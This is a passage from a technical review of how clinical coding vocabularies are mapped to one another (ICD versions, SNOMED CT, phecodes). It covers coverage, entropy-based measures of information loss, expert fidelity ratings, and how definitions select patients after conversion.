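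The biggest weakness of coverage is that it counts every mapping, however poor. The ten most common unmapped ICD-10 codes in the heart failure study were invalid, with a real three-character category followed by a final digit that ICD-10 does not use. The team could have mapped each one to its category, for example a specific kind of fall to W19, "Unspecified fall". This would have raised their coverage, but they decided against it because it would lose detail.

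### Information lost in a merger

Entropy gives a way to measure the detail that a merger removes. The mathematician Claude Shannon introduced it in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) as a measure of uncertainty, usually in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If X is the source code of a record chosen at random, and p(x) is the share of records with code x, the entropy of X is

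H(X) = Σ p(x) × log₂(1/p(x))

The loss in a conversion is the uncertainty about the source code that remains once the target code Y is known. This is the conditional entropy

H(X|Y) = Σ p(x, y) × log₂(1/p(x|y))

where p(x, y) is the share of all records with source x and target y, and p(x|y) is the share of the records with target y that came from x.

Suppose a clinic has 100 asthma patients, with 70 coded as mild, 20 as moderate and 10 as severe, and a map merges all three codes into "asthma". Every record now has the same target, so the loss is

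0.7 × log₂(1/0.7) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 1.16 bits per record

Someone restoring the original codes could ask about each patient "Was it mild?" and, if not, "Was it moderate?". This takes 1.3 questions on average. Asking about many patients together can bring the average closer to 1.16 but never below it. Shannon called this limit "equivocation" and proved that it is the least extra information a receiver needs to correct a message.

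For a merger, the loss also equals the drop in entropy, H(X) − H(Y). Baez, Fritz and Leinster (2011) proved in *A Characterization of Entropy in Terms of Information Loss* that, apart from the choice of unit, this is the only measure that meets three conditions. First, the loss from two successive conversions must equal the sum of their separate losses. Second, if some records go through one map and the rest through another, the overall loss must be the average of the two losses, weighted by the share of records. Third, a small change in how common the codes are must make only a small change in the loss. The asthma codes illustrate the first condition. Merging moderate with severe loses 0.28 bits per record, and merging the result with mild loses another 0.88, for the same total of 1.16.

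The measure depends on how often each code occurs, so the same map can lose different amounts of information in different hospitals. Merging a code with one that nobody uses loses nothing. The asthma merger would lose 1.58 bits per record if the three codes were equally common, but 0.16 bits if 98% of patients had mild asthma and 1% had each of the others.

This is reasonable as an average but can mislead anyone interested in a rare condition. With 98% of patients in the mild group, guessing "mild" is nearly always right, so the measured loss is small. However, the converted data no longer show which patients have severe asthma.

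Entropy also doesn't depend on what the codes mean. Merging two names for the same disease loses as many bits as merging type 1 and type 2 diabetic coma, if all four codes are equally common. A one-to-one map loses no bits even when every target is wrong. If a map sent "Zoster encephalitis" to "Herpes zoster myelitis" and sent nothing else there, this mapping would add nothing to H(X|Y), although the record would now name the wrong part of the nervous system.

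### Ambiguity created by a split

A split creates uncertainty about the target. This is the other conditional entropy,

H(Y|X) = Σ p(x, y) × log₂(1/p(y|x))

where p(y|x) is the share of records with source x that receive target y. Suppose the new vocabulary divides mild asthma into allergic and non-allergic, each equally likely, and keeps the moderate and severe codes. Choosing the target for a mild case takes one bit and the other cases need no choice, so H(Y|X) is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 bits per record.

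In this split, H(X|Y) is zero because both new codes still show that the asthma was mild. In the merger, H(X|Y) is 1.16, and H(Y|X) is zero because each old code has only one possible target. H(X|Y) therefore measures source detail that the target lacks, and H(Y|X) measures detail that the target requires but the source never had.

The drop in entropy is not a reliable measure of loss once a map contains splits. Fullwood and Parzygnat (2021), in *The information loss of a stochastic map*, point out that it can be negative, and it can also be zero when there is a real loss. Suppose half of a clinic's records have code A, a quarter have B and a quarter have C. A map merges B with C and splits A evenly in two. The entropy is 1.5 bits both before and after, but the merger has lost 0.5 bits per record and the split has added 0.5 bits of ambiguity. Fullwood and Parzygnat correct for this by adding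 the ambiguity back:

loss = H(X) − H(Y) + H(Y|X)

By one of Shannon's identities this equals H(X|Y), so in the example it gives the right answer, 0.5.

When maps can split concepts, the losses from successive conversions no longer always add up. If one map splits mild asthma evenly into allergic and non-allergic and the next merges them again, the second step loses one bit per mild case, but the two steps together lose nothing from the original record. Fullwood and Parzygnat prove that no measure that extends the loss for mergers to maps with splits can always add up without sometimes being negative. Adding the losses at each step can therefore give the wrong total, so anyone who converts data through an intermediate vocabulary has to compare the first codes with the last ones.

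Counting correct guesses cannot replace these measures. If a map merges two equally common diagnoses and a program later separates them by tossing a coin, about half of its answers will be right, but they will carry no information about which patient had which disease. Shannon made the same point about a noisy telegraph line. When 1 symbol in 100 is wrong, the line loses 0.081 bits per symbol, far more than 0.01, because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong.

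### Scores for the move to a new ICD

Published entropy scores for changes of ICD version mostly measure the ambiguity created when one old code splits into several new ones. Chen, Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *Leveraging Shannon Entropy to Validate the Transition between ICD-10 and ICD-11*, calculate an "uncertainty rate" for each ICD-10 code from the ICD-11 codes it could become. For M equally likely candidates, the rate is log₂ M. The code I25.1 has two candidates, BA80 and BA8Z, so its rate is 1 bit.

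Chen and colleagues also set the probabilities in two other ways, by title similarity and at random. None of the methods used the choices that coders actually make. If coders chose BA80 for 95% of I25.1 cases, the true ambiguity would be about 0.29 bits, and defaulting to BA80 would nearly always be right.

In their test on 377,589 hospital records, 86.21% had a rate between 0 and 0.5. With equally likely candidates, no rate can fall between 0 and 1, so these must be the records whose code had a single target. The paper gives the share that could not be mapped precisely as 17.79%, but the two shares would then add up to 104%, so the figure should probably be 13.79%. The results for another score, information gain, are harder to use because the abstract describes a figure of 57% as the share of records whose uncertainty tended to increase, while the results section describes it as the share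 whose uncertainty tended to fall.

Niyirora (2021), in *Entropic measures of complexity in a new medical coding system*, argues that the number of candidate codes is a poor guide when one old code needs several new codes together. Niyirora's first score is therefore log₂ of the number of valid ways to write the old code in the new vocabulary. One pacemaker operation and pelvic evisceration (removal of the pelvic organs) each have 16 candidate codes, which would give both a score of 4 bits if only candidates were counted. But the pacemaker codes form 216 valid combinations, for a score of 7.75 bits, while the evisceration codes form only two, for a score of 1 bit.

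The second score adds up the entropy at each character position of the candidate codes. It is meant to reflect how much the coder must look up, but it can be high even when the coder has nothing to decide. A low forceps delivery with episiotomy always maps to the same two new codes. This procedure scores 0 for combinations but 6 for characters, because the two codes differ in six of their seven characters.

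Niyirora applied both scores, along with the uncertainty rate of Chen and colleagues, to the General Equivalence Mappings for the 2015 American switch. The switch also replaced about 4,000 procedure codes in ICD-9-CM with about 72,000 in a new vocabulary, ICD-10-PCS. The table gives the mean scores in bits per source code.

| Conversion | Source codes | Number of candidates | Valid combinations | Variation in characters |
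|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses, ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM | 14,567 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Diagnoses, ICD-10-CM to ICD-9-CM | 69,823 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Procedures, ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-PCS | 3,672 | 2.74 | 3.03 | 2.76 |
| Procedures, ICD-10-PCS to ICD-9-CM | 71,924 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Converting old procedure codes to new ones was by far the most ambiguous task. A score of 2.74 bits represents the same uncertainty as choosing among six or seven equally likely codes. For diagnoses, at least three quarters of the codes in each direction had a single target and so scored zero.

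Niyirora excluded every code that had no target from these averages, although the loss for those codes is total. The averages also count each code once, so an operation that a hospital never performs has as much weight as one it performs every day. Both choices matter for patient data. Niyirora recommends weighting the scores by how often a hospital uses each code, but had no usage data.

The backward scores can also be low when much information is lost, because a code that is merged with others has only one target and so scores zero, however many codes share that target. Converting new procedure codes back to ICD-9-CM maps about 72,000 codes to about 4,000. If hospitals used all the new codes equally often, this would lose more than 4 bits per record, yet the mean scores are 0.25 or less. Niyirora interprets the forward scores as information gained, but they represent a gain only when coders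 use the new vocabulary directly and the notes contain the extra detail, since converting an old record cannot add that detail.

The three scores ranked the clinical areas in almost the same order for procedures. They agreed less for diagnoses converted from the new codes to the old, where the rank correlation between the combination and character scores was 0.57 (1 would mean identical rankings). Niyirora did not test whether coders made more mistakes on codes with high scores.

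### Expert ratings

Researchers also ask experts to rate semantic fidelity, which is how well the target code preserves the meaning of the source. ISO's five grades are one scale for this. *Lost in transformation* (Nestor, Krishna Murthy and colleagues, 2026) used a three-point scale, on which three kidney specialists rated each match from 0 (meaning not preserved) to 2 (meaning preserved). Expert ratings can reveal a one-to-one match to the wrong disease, which would score perfectly on both coverage and entropy.

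Experts do not always agree, though, and much of the disagreement can arise before grading. In *Assessing the Terminological Representation of Context Factors in Clinical Decision-Making* (2026), two reviewers separately looked for SNOMED CT concepts to match 189 factors that influence doctors' decisions, such as a patient's abilities. They chose the same concept for 130 factors (69%) and agreed on the grade for 116 of those (89%). They therefore agreed on both concept and grade for only 61% of all the factors, and they settled the rest by discussion.

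Ratings have other limits. Experts usually rate only the pairs that a map contains, so a map that leaves out every difficult code can still get excellent ratings. An unweighted average also counts a rare code as much as a common one. Experts who compare only the names of two codes may miss differences in how coders use them. For example, "acute" covers different periods for a heart attack in ICD-9-CM and ICD-10-CM.

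### Patients wrongly included or missed

The most direct test is to run the same search on the original and the converted data and compare the patients it finds. Patients found only in the converted data were wrongly included, and those found only in the original were missed. Researchers need to count both groups, because a search that misses 50 patients and wrongly adds 50 others still returns the right total.

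This test can reveal damage that coverage does not. In the heart failure conversion by Papez and colleagues, 97% of the records in the Read vocabulary had a target, but the converted data wrongly identified 18,819 patients as having chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Merged codes are a common cause of such errors. If a definition includes only one of two merged codes, the converted data cannot separate the two groups, but if it includes both, the merger does not affect the search.

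The result applies only to the definition that the researchers tested. The same diabetes map could give a perfect result for "any diabetic coma" and a poor one for "coma in type 1 diabetes". The comparison also treats the original codes as correct, although a coder may have made mistakes. Some differences are unrelated to vocabulary. For example, some patients were missing from the converted UK Biobank data because their diagnosis was dated outside the period that the database treats as complete.

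### Three maps of the same codes

The measures can disagree, as three different maps for the clinic's 100 asthma patients show. The first map merges all three severity codes into "asthma". The second maps mild asthma exactly and has no target for the other two, so the database stores 0 for both. The third splits mild asthma into allergic and non-allergic, with no rule for choosing between them, and maps the other two exactly.

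| Measure | Merge all three | Map only mild | Split mild in two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage by code | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Coverage by record | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Information lost, bits per record | 1.16 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Ambiguity, bits per record | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| ISO grades for mild, moderate and severe (0 is best) | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 4, 4 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Search for severe asthma | 90 wrongly included | 10 missed | No errors |
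| Search for any asthma | No errors | 30 missed | No errors |

The second map has much lower coverage than the first but loses less information, because the code 0 acts as a target that merges only moderate and severe cases. An assessor who excluded the codes without a target, as Niyirora did, would find no loss in the second map, and an expert who rated only its one matched pair would give it the highest rating. Nestor and colleagues found a similar reversal in real data, where the vocabulary with the highest coverage of kidney codes had the lowest expert ratings.

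The third map does best on most of the measures but has the most ambiguity, which the table's searches do not test. A search for allergic asthma would test it, because the software would have had to guess which of the 70 mild cases to include. The first map loses the most information of the three, but for counting everyone with asthma it is as good as the third and much better than the second.

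## How much is lost when codes are mapped?

Published figures for the share of codes that survive mapping range from less than a quarter to all. Some of this variation arises because some pairs of vocabularies differ more than others, but much of it comes from how each team chose its codes and what it accepted as a match.

### The American switch from ICD-9-CM

*Comparative Analysis of ICD-10-CM with ICD-11 for Morbidity Coding* (Fung, Pickett and colleagues, 2021) reports that the GEMs, the official American maps, give an exact match in ICD-10-CM for only 24.3% of ICD-9-CM codes. Exact matches are even rarer for procedures, where more than 97% of the old codes have only approximate matches, according to Boyd, Li and colleagues in *ICD-10 procedure codes produce transition challenges*.

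An approximate match can still be easy to use if the same two codes always go together. Boyd's group therefore measured how tangled the maps are, using a method from *The discriminatory cost of ICD-10-CM transition between clinical specialties* (2013). The method treats each code as a point in a network and each entry in the forward and backward files as an arrow between two points, then sorts the ICD-9-CM codes into five patterns. In *Transition to international classification of disease version 10, clinical modification*, Caskey, Abutahoun and colleagues (2018) counted these patterns in internal medicine doctors' 2010 bills to Illinois Medicaid, the state's public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

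| Pattern | What the maps link | Codes | Visits | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | One old code and one new code | 34% | 35% | 32% |
| Class-to-subclass | One old code to several new ones (a split) | 26% | 27% | 23% |
| Subclass-to-class | Several old codes to one new one (a merger) | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Convoluted | Several old and several new codes, with links that do not match in both directions | 25% | 22% | 30% |
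| No mapping | Nothing | 2% | 1% | 1% |

"Other appendectomy" (47.09) is a simple split. It maps to one of three new codes, depending on how the surgeon reached the appendix, and all three map back to 47.09. The mapping for the old code 45.16, an endoscopy of the upper digestive tract with a biopsy, is convoluted. The forward file maps it to six new codes, while the backward file maps those six and 14 others to it. One of the six, for diagnostic drainage of the oesophagus through an endoscope, is also linked in both directions to 42.24, a biopsy of the oesophagus alone. An analyst who converts 45.16 forward and then back may end up with a different procedure.

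Boyd's group found that 36% of diagnosis mappings were convoluted, ranging from 5% in haematology to 60% in obstetrics and injuries. *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* (Kusnoor, Blasingame and colleagues, 2019) attributes the 36% to Illinois Medicaid data, but the original abstract gives a different figure for those data, with convoluted diagnoses accounting for 27% of the costs of 24,008 emergency department visits. For procedures, the convoluted share was 55%, but its base is uncertain because Boyd and Li's paper gives this figure both for the procedures in the Illinois data and for all 3,878 old procedure codes.

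The share of convoluted mappings also depends on the direction of the mapping. Boyd's group later classified the mappings from the ICD-10-CM side, and Fierce Healthcare's *Tools tackle complexity of translating codes to ICD-10* reports 57,013 convoluted mappings, which would be more than 80% of the roughly 69,000 ICD-10-CM codes. Direction also affects ordinary conversions. Caskey and colleagues point out that the forward file reaches only 24% of the ICD-10-CM codes, so converting old records with it will never produce the other 76%.

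A convoluted mapping is a reason to check the map, but the diagnosis may still have kept its meaning. Caskey's team had four internists review 235 common convoluted codes and the 60 most heavily used codes from the simpler patterns. The internists judged 166 of the 295 codes (56%) to be clinically consistent after mapping. Even if all 60 simpler codes were among the 166, 106 of the 235 convoluted codes (45%) were judged consistent.

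The internists found problems with the other 129 codes. In 36 cases the new code dropped an important distinction. "Angina decubitus", chest pain that comes on when the patient lies down, became "Other forms of angina pectoris". In 54 cases the categories overlapped, as when "Other and unspecified hyperlipidemia" could become either "Hyperlipidemia, unspecified" or "Other hyperlipidemia", with no obvious way for a doctor to choose between them. In 39 cases the new code meant something else, as when pain in several joints became pain in one unspecified joint. The 129 codes accounted for 14.5% of payments. The internists agreed only moderately at first (a kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), so the totals depend on their later discussions.

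The same maps can look nearly perfect for another purpose. American officials had to rebuild the lists of codes that sort hospital stays into payment groups. HHS's *ICD 10 MS DRG Conversion Project Slides* report that, for the digestive system, the GEMs converted 95% of the codes on these lists with no need for review, and 91% of the procedure codes. A payment list only has to contain every new code that belongs to its group. Splitting an old code into several does no harm if all the new codes stay on the same list, because nobody has to decide which of them describes a particular patient.

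### What ICD-11 could not express

In 2021, Fung and colleagues mainly asked whether the United States could adopt ICD-11 without writing its own version. They took the most common ICD-10-CM codes in each chapter until these covered 60% of patients, which gave 943 codes, or 1.3% of the total. Most came from the 2017 claims of 61 million patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The codes for pregnancy, newborns and birth defects came from a medical centre in Nebraska. Two coding experts separately looked for the ICD-11 equivalent of each code and then settled their differences. They ignored phrases that only mark missing information, such as "unspecified".

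ICD-11 fully represented 222 of the codes (23.5%) without postcoordination (combining codes). Postcoordination added another 81 (8.6%), such as myopia in both eyes, which a coder can write as "Myopia" plus "Bilateral". The remaining 640 codes (67.9%) lost part of their meaning. The table gives the reasons, and its rows add up to more than 640 because some codes failed for several reasons.

| Reason | Codes | Example |
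|---|---|---|
| No way to add the episode of care | 375 | Abrasion of the right knee, initial encounter |
| No way to add the side of the body | 53 | Tinnitus in both ears |
| No way to add how a drug caused harm | 35 | Adverse effect of a correctly given anticoagulant |
| No way to add the trimester | 16 | Maternal hypertension, third trimester |
| Other missing details, such as anatomy or a device | 245 | Abrasion of the nose |
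| Residual category | 131 | "Other ascites" |
| ICD-11 target narrower than the source | 13 | Rhabdomyolysis |

Rhabdomyolysis is a breakdown of muscle tissue. ICD-11's index maps the term to "Idiopathic rhabdomyolysis", which means the cause is unknown, so the conversion adds a claim the doctor did not make. Postcoordination cannot remove that claim, because it can only make a code more specific.

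More than half of the 640 failures involved the episode of care. Hospitals need that detail to tell a new injury from a follow-up visit, but it does not change what the injury is. Fung and colleagues calculated that adding nine extension codes (three each for the episode of care, the trimester and the type of drug exposure) and allowing a side to be added to any body part would raise the share of codes fully represented from 32.1% to 58.7%.

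They also checked whether codes that seemed equivalent covered the same conditions. For about 10% of the codes, notes or index entries in the two classifications conflicted. In ICD-10-CM, for example, "Constipation, unspecified" excludes fecal impaction, while in ICD-11 "Constipation" includes it. Most conflicts would affect only some patients with the code, and four or fewer codes needed a different target.

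The headline figure of 23.5% depends heavily on the averaging method. The first row of the table below counts every code equally. Injuries and poisonings made up 363 of the 943 codes, and ICD-11 fully represented none of them, mostly because it lacked the episode of care.

| Way of counting the same results | Without postcoordination | With postcoordination |
|---|---|---|
| All 943 codes | 23.5% | 32.1% |
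| The 580 codes outside the injury chapter | 38.3% | 52.2% |
| Average of the 21 chapters | 47.1% | 57.8% |
| Average of the 21 chapters, with codes weighted by use | 53.1% | 61.4% |

Weighting by use usually raises the figures because, within a chapter, the most common codes tend to be simple ones that ICD-11 also has. ICD-11 fully represented 64% of the circulatory codes without postcoordination, and those codes made up 88% of use. In the chapter on mental disorders, however, weighting lowered the share with a full match from 60% to 55%.

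Fung and colleagues compared their 23.5% with the 24.3% for the previous switch and concluded that moving to ICD-11 might be no more disruptive. The two figures are not comparable enough to give that conclusion much support. The earlier figure covers every ICD-9-CM code and comes from the official maps, while the later one covers a small set of common codes that two experts judged by their own rules. The experts also used the September 2020 version of ICD-11, which WHO has since updated.

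### What counts as a match

Two years later the same two experts recoded nearly the same codes and got very different results. In *A practical strategy to use the ICD-11 for morbidity coding*, Fung, Xu and colleagues kept 909 of the common codes and added nearly all of the digestive chapter, for a total of 1,725. They worked in steps, and each step covered only the codes that still had no exact match. ICD-11's stem codes matched 35.2% of the codes. Adding entries from the Foundation, the larger database from which WHO draws ICD-11's published list, raised the total to 46.5%, and postcoordination with existing codes raised it to 89.4%. Another 7.1% needed new extension codes, and 3.5% needed new stem codes.

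Among the 909 common codes alone, 91.5% had an exact match after postcoordination, compared with 32.1% of the original 943, mainly because the rules changed. In 2021 the experts could use only the combinations that ICD-11's software offered, so they could not combine "tinnitus" with "bilateral". In 2023 they allowed any combination that made clinical sense. They also accepted residual categories as exact matches if the two seemed to correspond, and took a term's presence in ICD-11's index as evidence of a match. Under these rules, "Sleep apnea, unspecified" and "Obstructive sleep apnea" both matched ICD-11's "Obstructive sleep apnoea" exactly, although the conversion merges them and gives some patients a more specific diagnosis than their doctors recorded.

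Fung and colleagues call the 2023 result a best case. It assumes that hospitals can record combined codes, which most health data standards did not support at the time, and that someone first reconciles the coding guidelines. Even under these assumptions, one code had no match, because ICD-10-CM treats fecal impaction as a kind of intestinal obstruction and excludes constipation from it, and the experts could not reconcile this with ICD-11.

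The digestive codes also show how much the match rate depends on which codes are sampled. In 2021, 64% of the common digestive codes had a full match without postcoordination. When the team included the rest of the chapter, 38.7% had a matching stem code, despite the looser rules. A study of common codes therefore gives a poor estimate for rare diseases.

Jang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Applicability of Multiple International Terminology Systems in Oncology*, report the highest mapping rates of all. They mapped 3,472 terms to SNOMED CT from the records of 66,380 patients with six kinds of cancer at South Korea's National Cancer Center. In each of seven areas, from diagnoses to radiotherapy, between 98.3% and 100% of the terms had a target. The few that didn't were mostly too vague to match reliably.

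These mapping rates include codes mapped to a broader target. Exact matches made up 97.8% of diagnoses and 100% of medicines, but only 56.7% of imaging tests and 59.3% of radiotherapy terms. SNOMED CT could not express whether a patient was lying down or standing for a scan, or how many beams a radiotherapy plan used. Jang's team counted a narrower target as a failure, a stricter rule than some studies use. But they did not count the loss of brand names or billing details, because SNOMED CT's international edition excludes these by design. A medicine could therefore count as an exact match even if its brand name was lost.

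Jang and colleagues also allowed postcoordination (combining concepts to express a term), which accounts for much of the difference between their results and those of earlier Korean studies. In laboratory tests, 98.3% of their terms had an exact match, but only about a fifth of these matches were single existing concepts. Combining concepts also raised match rates in two of the earlier studies they cite, from 38.2% to 90.4% for laboratory tests in one and from 31.9% to 63.6% for treatments and operations in the other.

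Even two national versions of ICD-10 do not match completely. *Transferability of a US claims-based machine learning model for ATTRwt-CM identification* reports that researchers had to convert German codes to American ones before testing a program that looks for a rare heart disease. Of 946 codes, 721 (76%) matched exactly and 119 matched only on the first three characters. The researchers assigned the remaining 106 by hand, so every code was mapped, but nearly a quarter had no exact counterpart.

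### Coders reading the same charts

Experts' comparisons of code lists can't show how coders would code real patients. Eastwood, Southern and colleagues (2022) tested this at three Calgary hospitals in *Field testing a new ICD coding system*. Six coders coded 2,896 hospital charts in a 2018 test version of ICD-11, without seeing the codes other coders had already assigned in ICD-10-CA, the Canadian version of ICD-10. Of the 2,018 main conditions compared, the codes matched completely for 1,403 (69.5%), partially for 339 (16.8%) and not at all for 276 (13.7%).

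Eastwood and colleagues combine the first two groups and report that 86.3% matched. They describe partial matches as the same concept with more detail in one system. This fits some of their examples, such as "Adenocarcinoma of prostate" and "Malignant neoplasm of prostate", but not others. One pair matches a stone in the ureter to a stone in the kidney, and another matches a blockage that has caused kidney swelling to a narrowing "without hydronephrosis", meaning without that swelling. A researcher looking for patients with only one of the conditions in a pair would consider these mismatches.

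The test also mixed disagreement between the classifications with disagreement between coders, since different people coded the charts in each system and coders can disagree even when they use the same one. When pairs of coders read the same charts in ICD-11, their agreement on the general category of the main condition had a kappa of only 0.50 after the first 40 charts, rising to 0.88 after more training. The researchers had no equivalent figure for the original ICD-10-CA coding, so they could not work out how much of the 13.7% came from the classifications. They also compared general categories instead of full codes, which would hide the loss of finer details.

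The complete-match rate is three times Fung's 23.5%, mostly because of the study design. ICD-10-CA has about 12,400 codes, compared with more than 72,000 in ICD-10-CM, so it has less detail to lose. Each chart also counted once, for its main condition, so common diagnoses had more weight than rare ones.

### Coverage against fidelity

Broad categories make high coverage easy because almost any source code fits into one of them. In the Korean cancer study, the national classification of diseases covered 100% of the diagnoses, but mapping "Adenocarcinoma of sigmoid colon" to "Malignant neoplasm of sigmoid colon" lost the type of tumour. SNOMED CT covered 99.9% of the diagnoses and had an exact concept for this one.

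The kidney study by Nestor and colleagues measured both properties on the same codes. The researchers searched the ICD vocabularies for kidney diagnoses and kept the 585 codes that at least two patients had in the records of a large New York health system. These codes covered 571,435 people. The team mapped the codes to phecodes, the broad groups that genetic studies use, and to SNOMED CT. They also mapped them to two specialised vocabularies, the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) for signs of disease and Online Mendelian Inheritance in Man (OMIM) for inherited disorders. Three kidney specialists who had not built the maps rated the matches good, fair or poor, and the study used their median rating. The last column below multiplies the two measures.

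| Target | Codes with a target | Matches rated good | Matches rated poor | Good matches as a share of all 585 codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phecodes | 558 (95%) | 22% | 39% | 21% |
| SNOMED CT | 202 (35%) | 99% | 0% | 34% |
| OMIM | 76 (13%) | 96% | 0% | 12% |
| HPO | 70 (12%) | 99% | 0% | 12% |

SNOMED CT gave more codes a good match than phecodes did, although it covered only about a third as many codes. If a fair match is enough, phecodes matched more codes, with 343 (59%) compared with 202 (35%) for SNOMED CT.

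Much of this contrast probably comes from how Nestor's team built the maps. They linked ICD codes to SNOMED CT through the UMLS, which joins two terms only if its editors judged that they mean the same thing. This method finds few matches, but nearly all are good. SNOMED CT may therefore be able to represent more than the 35% of kidney diagnoses matched this way. The OHDSI maps, which accept broader targets, would cover more, but some of the extra matches would earn lower ratings.

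Phecodes are designed to group many codes together. The 558 mapped codes went to 87 phecodes, and 14 of those phecodes received 333 of the codes. IgA nephropathy and membranous nephropathy, two diseases of the kidney's filters with different causes and treatments, can end up in the same group, "proliferative glomerulonephritis". Merging them gives a genetic study more patients but makes it harder to detect a variant that affects only one of the two diseases.

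Nestor and colleagues expected targets that merged more codes to have worse matches. Across all four vocabularies, the odds of a better rating fell by about two thirds for each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the number of merged codes (odds ratio 0.33). But this mostly compares phecodes with three vocabularies that merge very little. Within phecodes alone the association was weaker, with an odds ratio of 0.65, or 0.75 after adjustment for the ICD version, the number of patients and the type of kidney disease.

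That estimate still treated every code as independent, although codes in the same phecode share a target and so tend to get similar ratings. Allowing for this widened the 95% confidence interval to 0.50–1.14. Since an odds ratio of 1 means no effect, the data are consistent with anything from a substantial drop in quality to a slight improvement. Merging was linked to whether a match was good rather than fair or poor, but it did not predict which matches were poor.

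Some of the worst matches did not involve merging codes. The specialists rated 60% of the 20 codes that had a phecode to themselves as poor matches, compared with 41% of codes in phecodes that contained ten or more codes. A category can be much too broad for a code even if no other code maps to it, as "Other symptoms/disorders of urinary system" would be for a kidney disease. The study also counted only kidney codes, so a phecode with one of these may have included many codes from other areas of medicine.

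The way researchers make phecode maps may add to the problem. Wu and colleagues matched 515 ICD-10-CM codes to phecodes by name but linked 82,287 through ICD-9-CM, accepting approximate GEMs matches. Any detail that is new in ICD-10-CM disappears at this intermediate step. Nestor's team used a different phecode map, from the Department of Veterans Affairs, so this may not explain their ratings.

The ratings are also limited because the specialists saw only the names of the codes, without their place in the hierarchy or the purpose of the vocabulary, and all the codes came from a single health system. Nestor and colleagues caution against reading the results as a ranking. HPO and OMIM scored well because they cover a small, specialised set of conditions, but the researchers recommend phecodes for large searches across many diseases. For rare kidney diseases, they advise keeping the original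 ICD codes or using SNOMED CT.

The Korean cancer terms and the 2023 ICD-11 study both suggest that postcoordination can combine high coverage with high fidelity, but it also gives coders more decisions on which to disagree. When Fung's two experts worked separately in 2021, they chose the same main ICD-11 code for 75.9% of the 943 codes, and agreed on both the main code and everything added to it for only 61.4%. Jang and colleagues report disagreement on no more than 1.3% of terms in any area, but their reviewers were checking a colleague's finished answer, which makes agreement much more likely than if they had worked independently.

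Trained hospital coders also had difficulty combining codes in a pilot of ICD-11 at 59 Chinese hospitals. Their accuracy on a coding exam was 92.2% when only one stem code counted and 82.9% when the combined codes counted too, according to *Methodologies and key considerations for implementing the International Classification of Diseases-11th revision*. Some of the detail that postcoordination can preserve is therefore lost or recorded wrongly when people enter it.

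## Does a definition still pick out the same patients after translation?

Whether a study finds the right patients after a translation depends partly on which of three things the researchers translate, and the losses differ widely among them. The first is the records, meaning the codes stored for each patient. The second is the formal definition that a computer runs on those records. It contains a concept set, which is the list of codes that count as the condition, and usually some logic, such as a requirement for two visits within a year. The third is the prose definition in a published paper, which a reader has to turn into a formal definition before running it. A hospital that converts its data from ICD-9-CM to SNOMED CT translates its records, and its researchers must then translate their formal definitions to match. A team that repeats a published study on the same database may translate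 only the prose. In each case, the translation succeeds if the definition still selects the same cohort, or group of patients.

### Nine definitions at one medical centre

Hripcsak and colleagues tested records and formal definitions together, using nine validated definitions that the eMERGE research initiative had published online. Two were for heart failure: a narrow one for selecting study patients and a broad one for excluding them. The team tested only the concept sets, without the surrounding logic, so a patient joined a cohort if any listed code had ever appeared in their record.

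The patients came from the database of a New York medical centre, which covers more than five million people. It held about 30 years of ICD-9-CM codes, plus ICD-10-CM codes from October 2015 onwards, and OHDSI's maps converted both to SNOMED CT. The team ran each definition on the unconverted codes to find out which patients it should select. Only the rheumatoid arthritis definition already had ICD-10-CM codes, so for the rest the team went through the possible codes one by one and added those that fitted the original authors' intent.

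They then translated the concept sets into SNOMED CT by hand and with four simple programs. Translating by hand took between an hour and two days per set. The simplest program replaced each code with its target in OHDSI's map. Another also added every concept below each target in the SNOMED CT hierarchy, and the other two added these lower concepts only in some cases. The table gives the number of patients wrongly included, then the number missed, for the hand translations and two of the programs.

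| Definition | Patients it should find | Hand-made list | Direct translation | Direct translation plus all lower concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure, to choose patients | 75,626 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1,332 / 0 |
| Heart failure, to rule patients out | 75,958 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1,332 | 0 / 0 |
| Type 1 diabetes | 27,935 | 0 / 23 | 108 / 67 | 943 / 0 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 126,828 | 3 / 30 | 34 / 1,486 | 1,317 / 0 |
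| Appendicitis | 9,920 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 8 | 0 / 0 |
| Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) | 14,547 | 0 / 19 | 1,359 / 19 | 1,359 / 0 |
| Cataract | 50,953 | 39 / 2 | 39 / 26 | 2,451 / 0 |
| Crohn's disease | 4,679 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 9,793 | 0 / 25 | 0 / 25 | 25,151 / 0 |

Hripcsak and colleagues calculate an error rate by adding the two kinds of error and dividing by the number of patients the definition should find. For the hand-made lists, the highest rates were 0.26% for rheumatoid arthritis and 0.13% for ADHD. The other seven were below 0.1%, and four of those had no errors. For comparison, the team cites earlier studies in which 14% of diagnosis codes were wrong and 0.5% of notes were in the wrong patient's record.

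The programs did much worse. The direct translation had an error rate of nearly 10% for ADHD. Adding all the lower concepts brought 25,151 extra patients into the rheumatoid arthritis cohort, an error rate of 257%. That definition includes the ICD-9-CM heading 714, "Rheumatoid arthritis and other inflammatory polyarthropathies", and its SNOMED CT counterpart probably covers many other joint diseases. The extra patients disappeared when a program did not add the concepts below any target that already had a child on the list, which fits this explanation.

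Leaving out the lower concepts made the definition miss patients instead, because many ICD-10-CM codes map to more specific SNOMED CT concepts than the old codes do. The direct translation missed 1,486 patients with type 2 diabetes, as many as the original ICD-9-CM list did.

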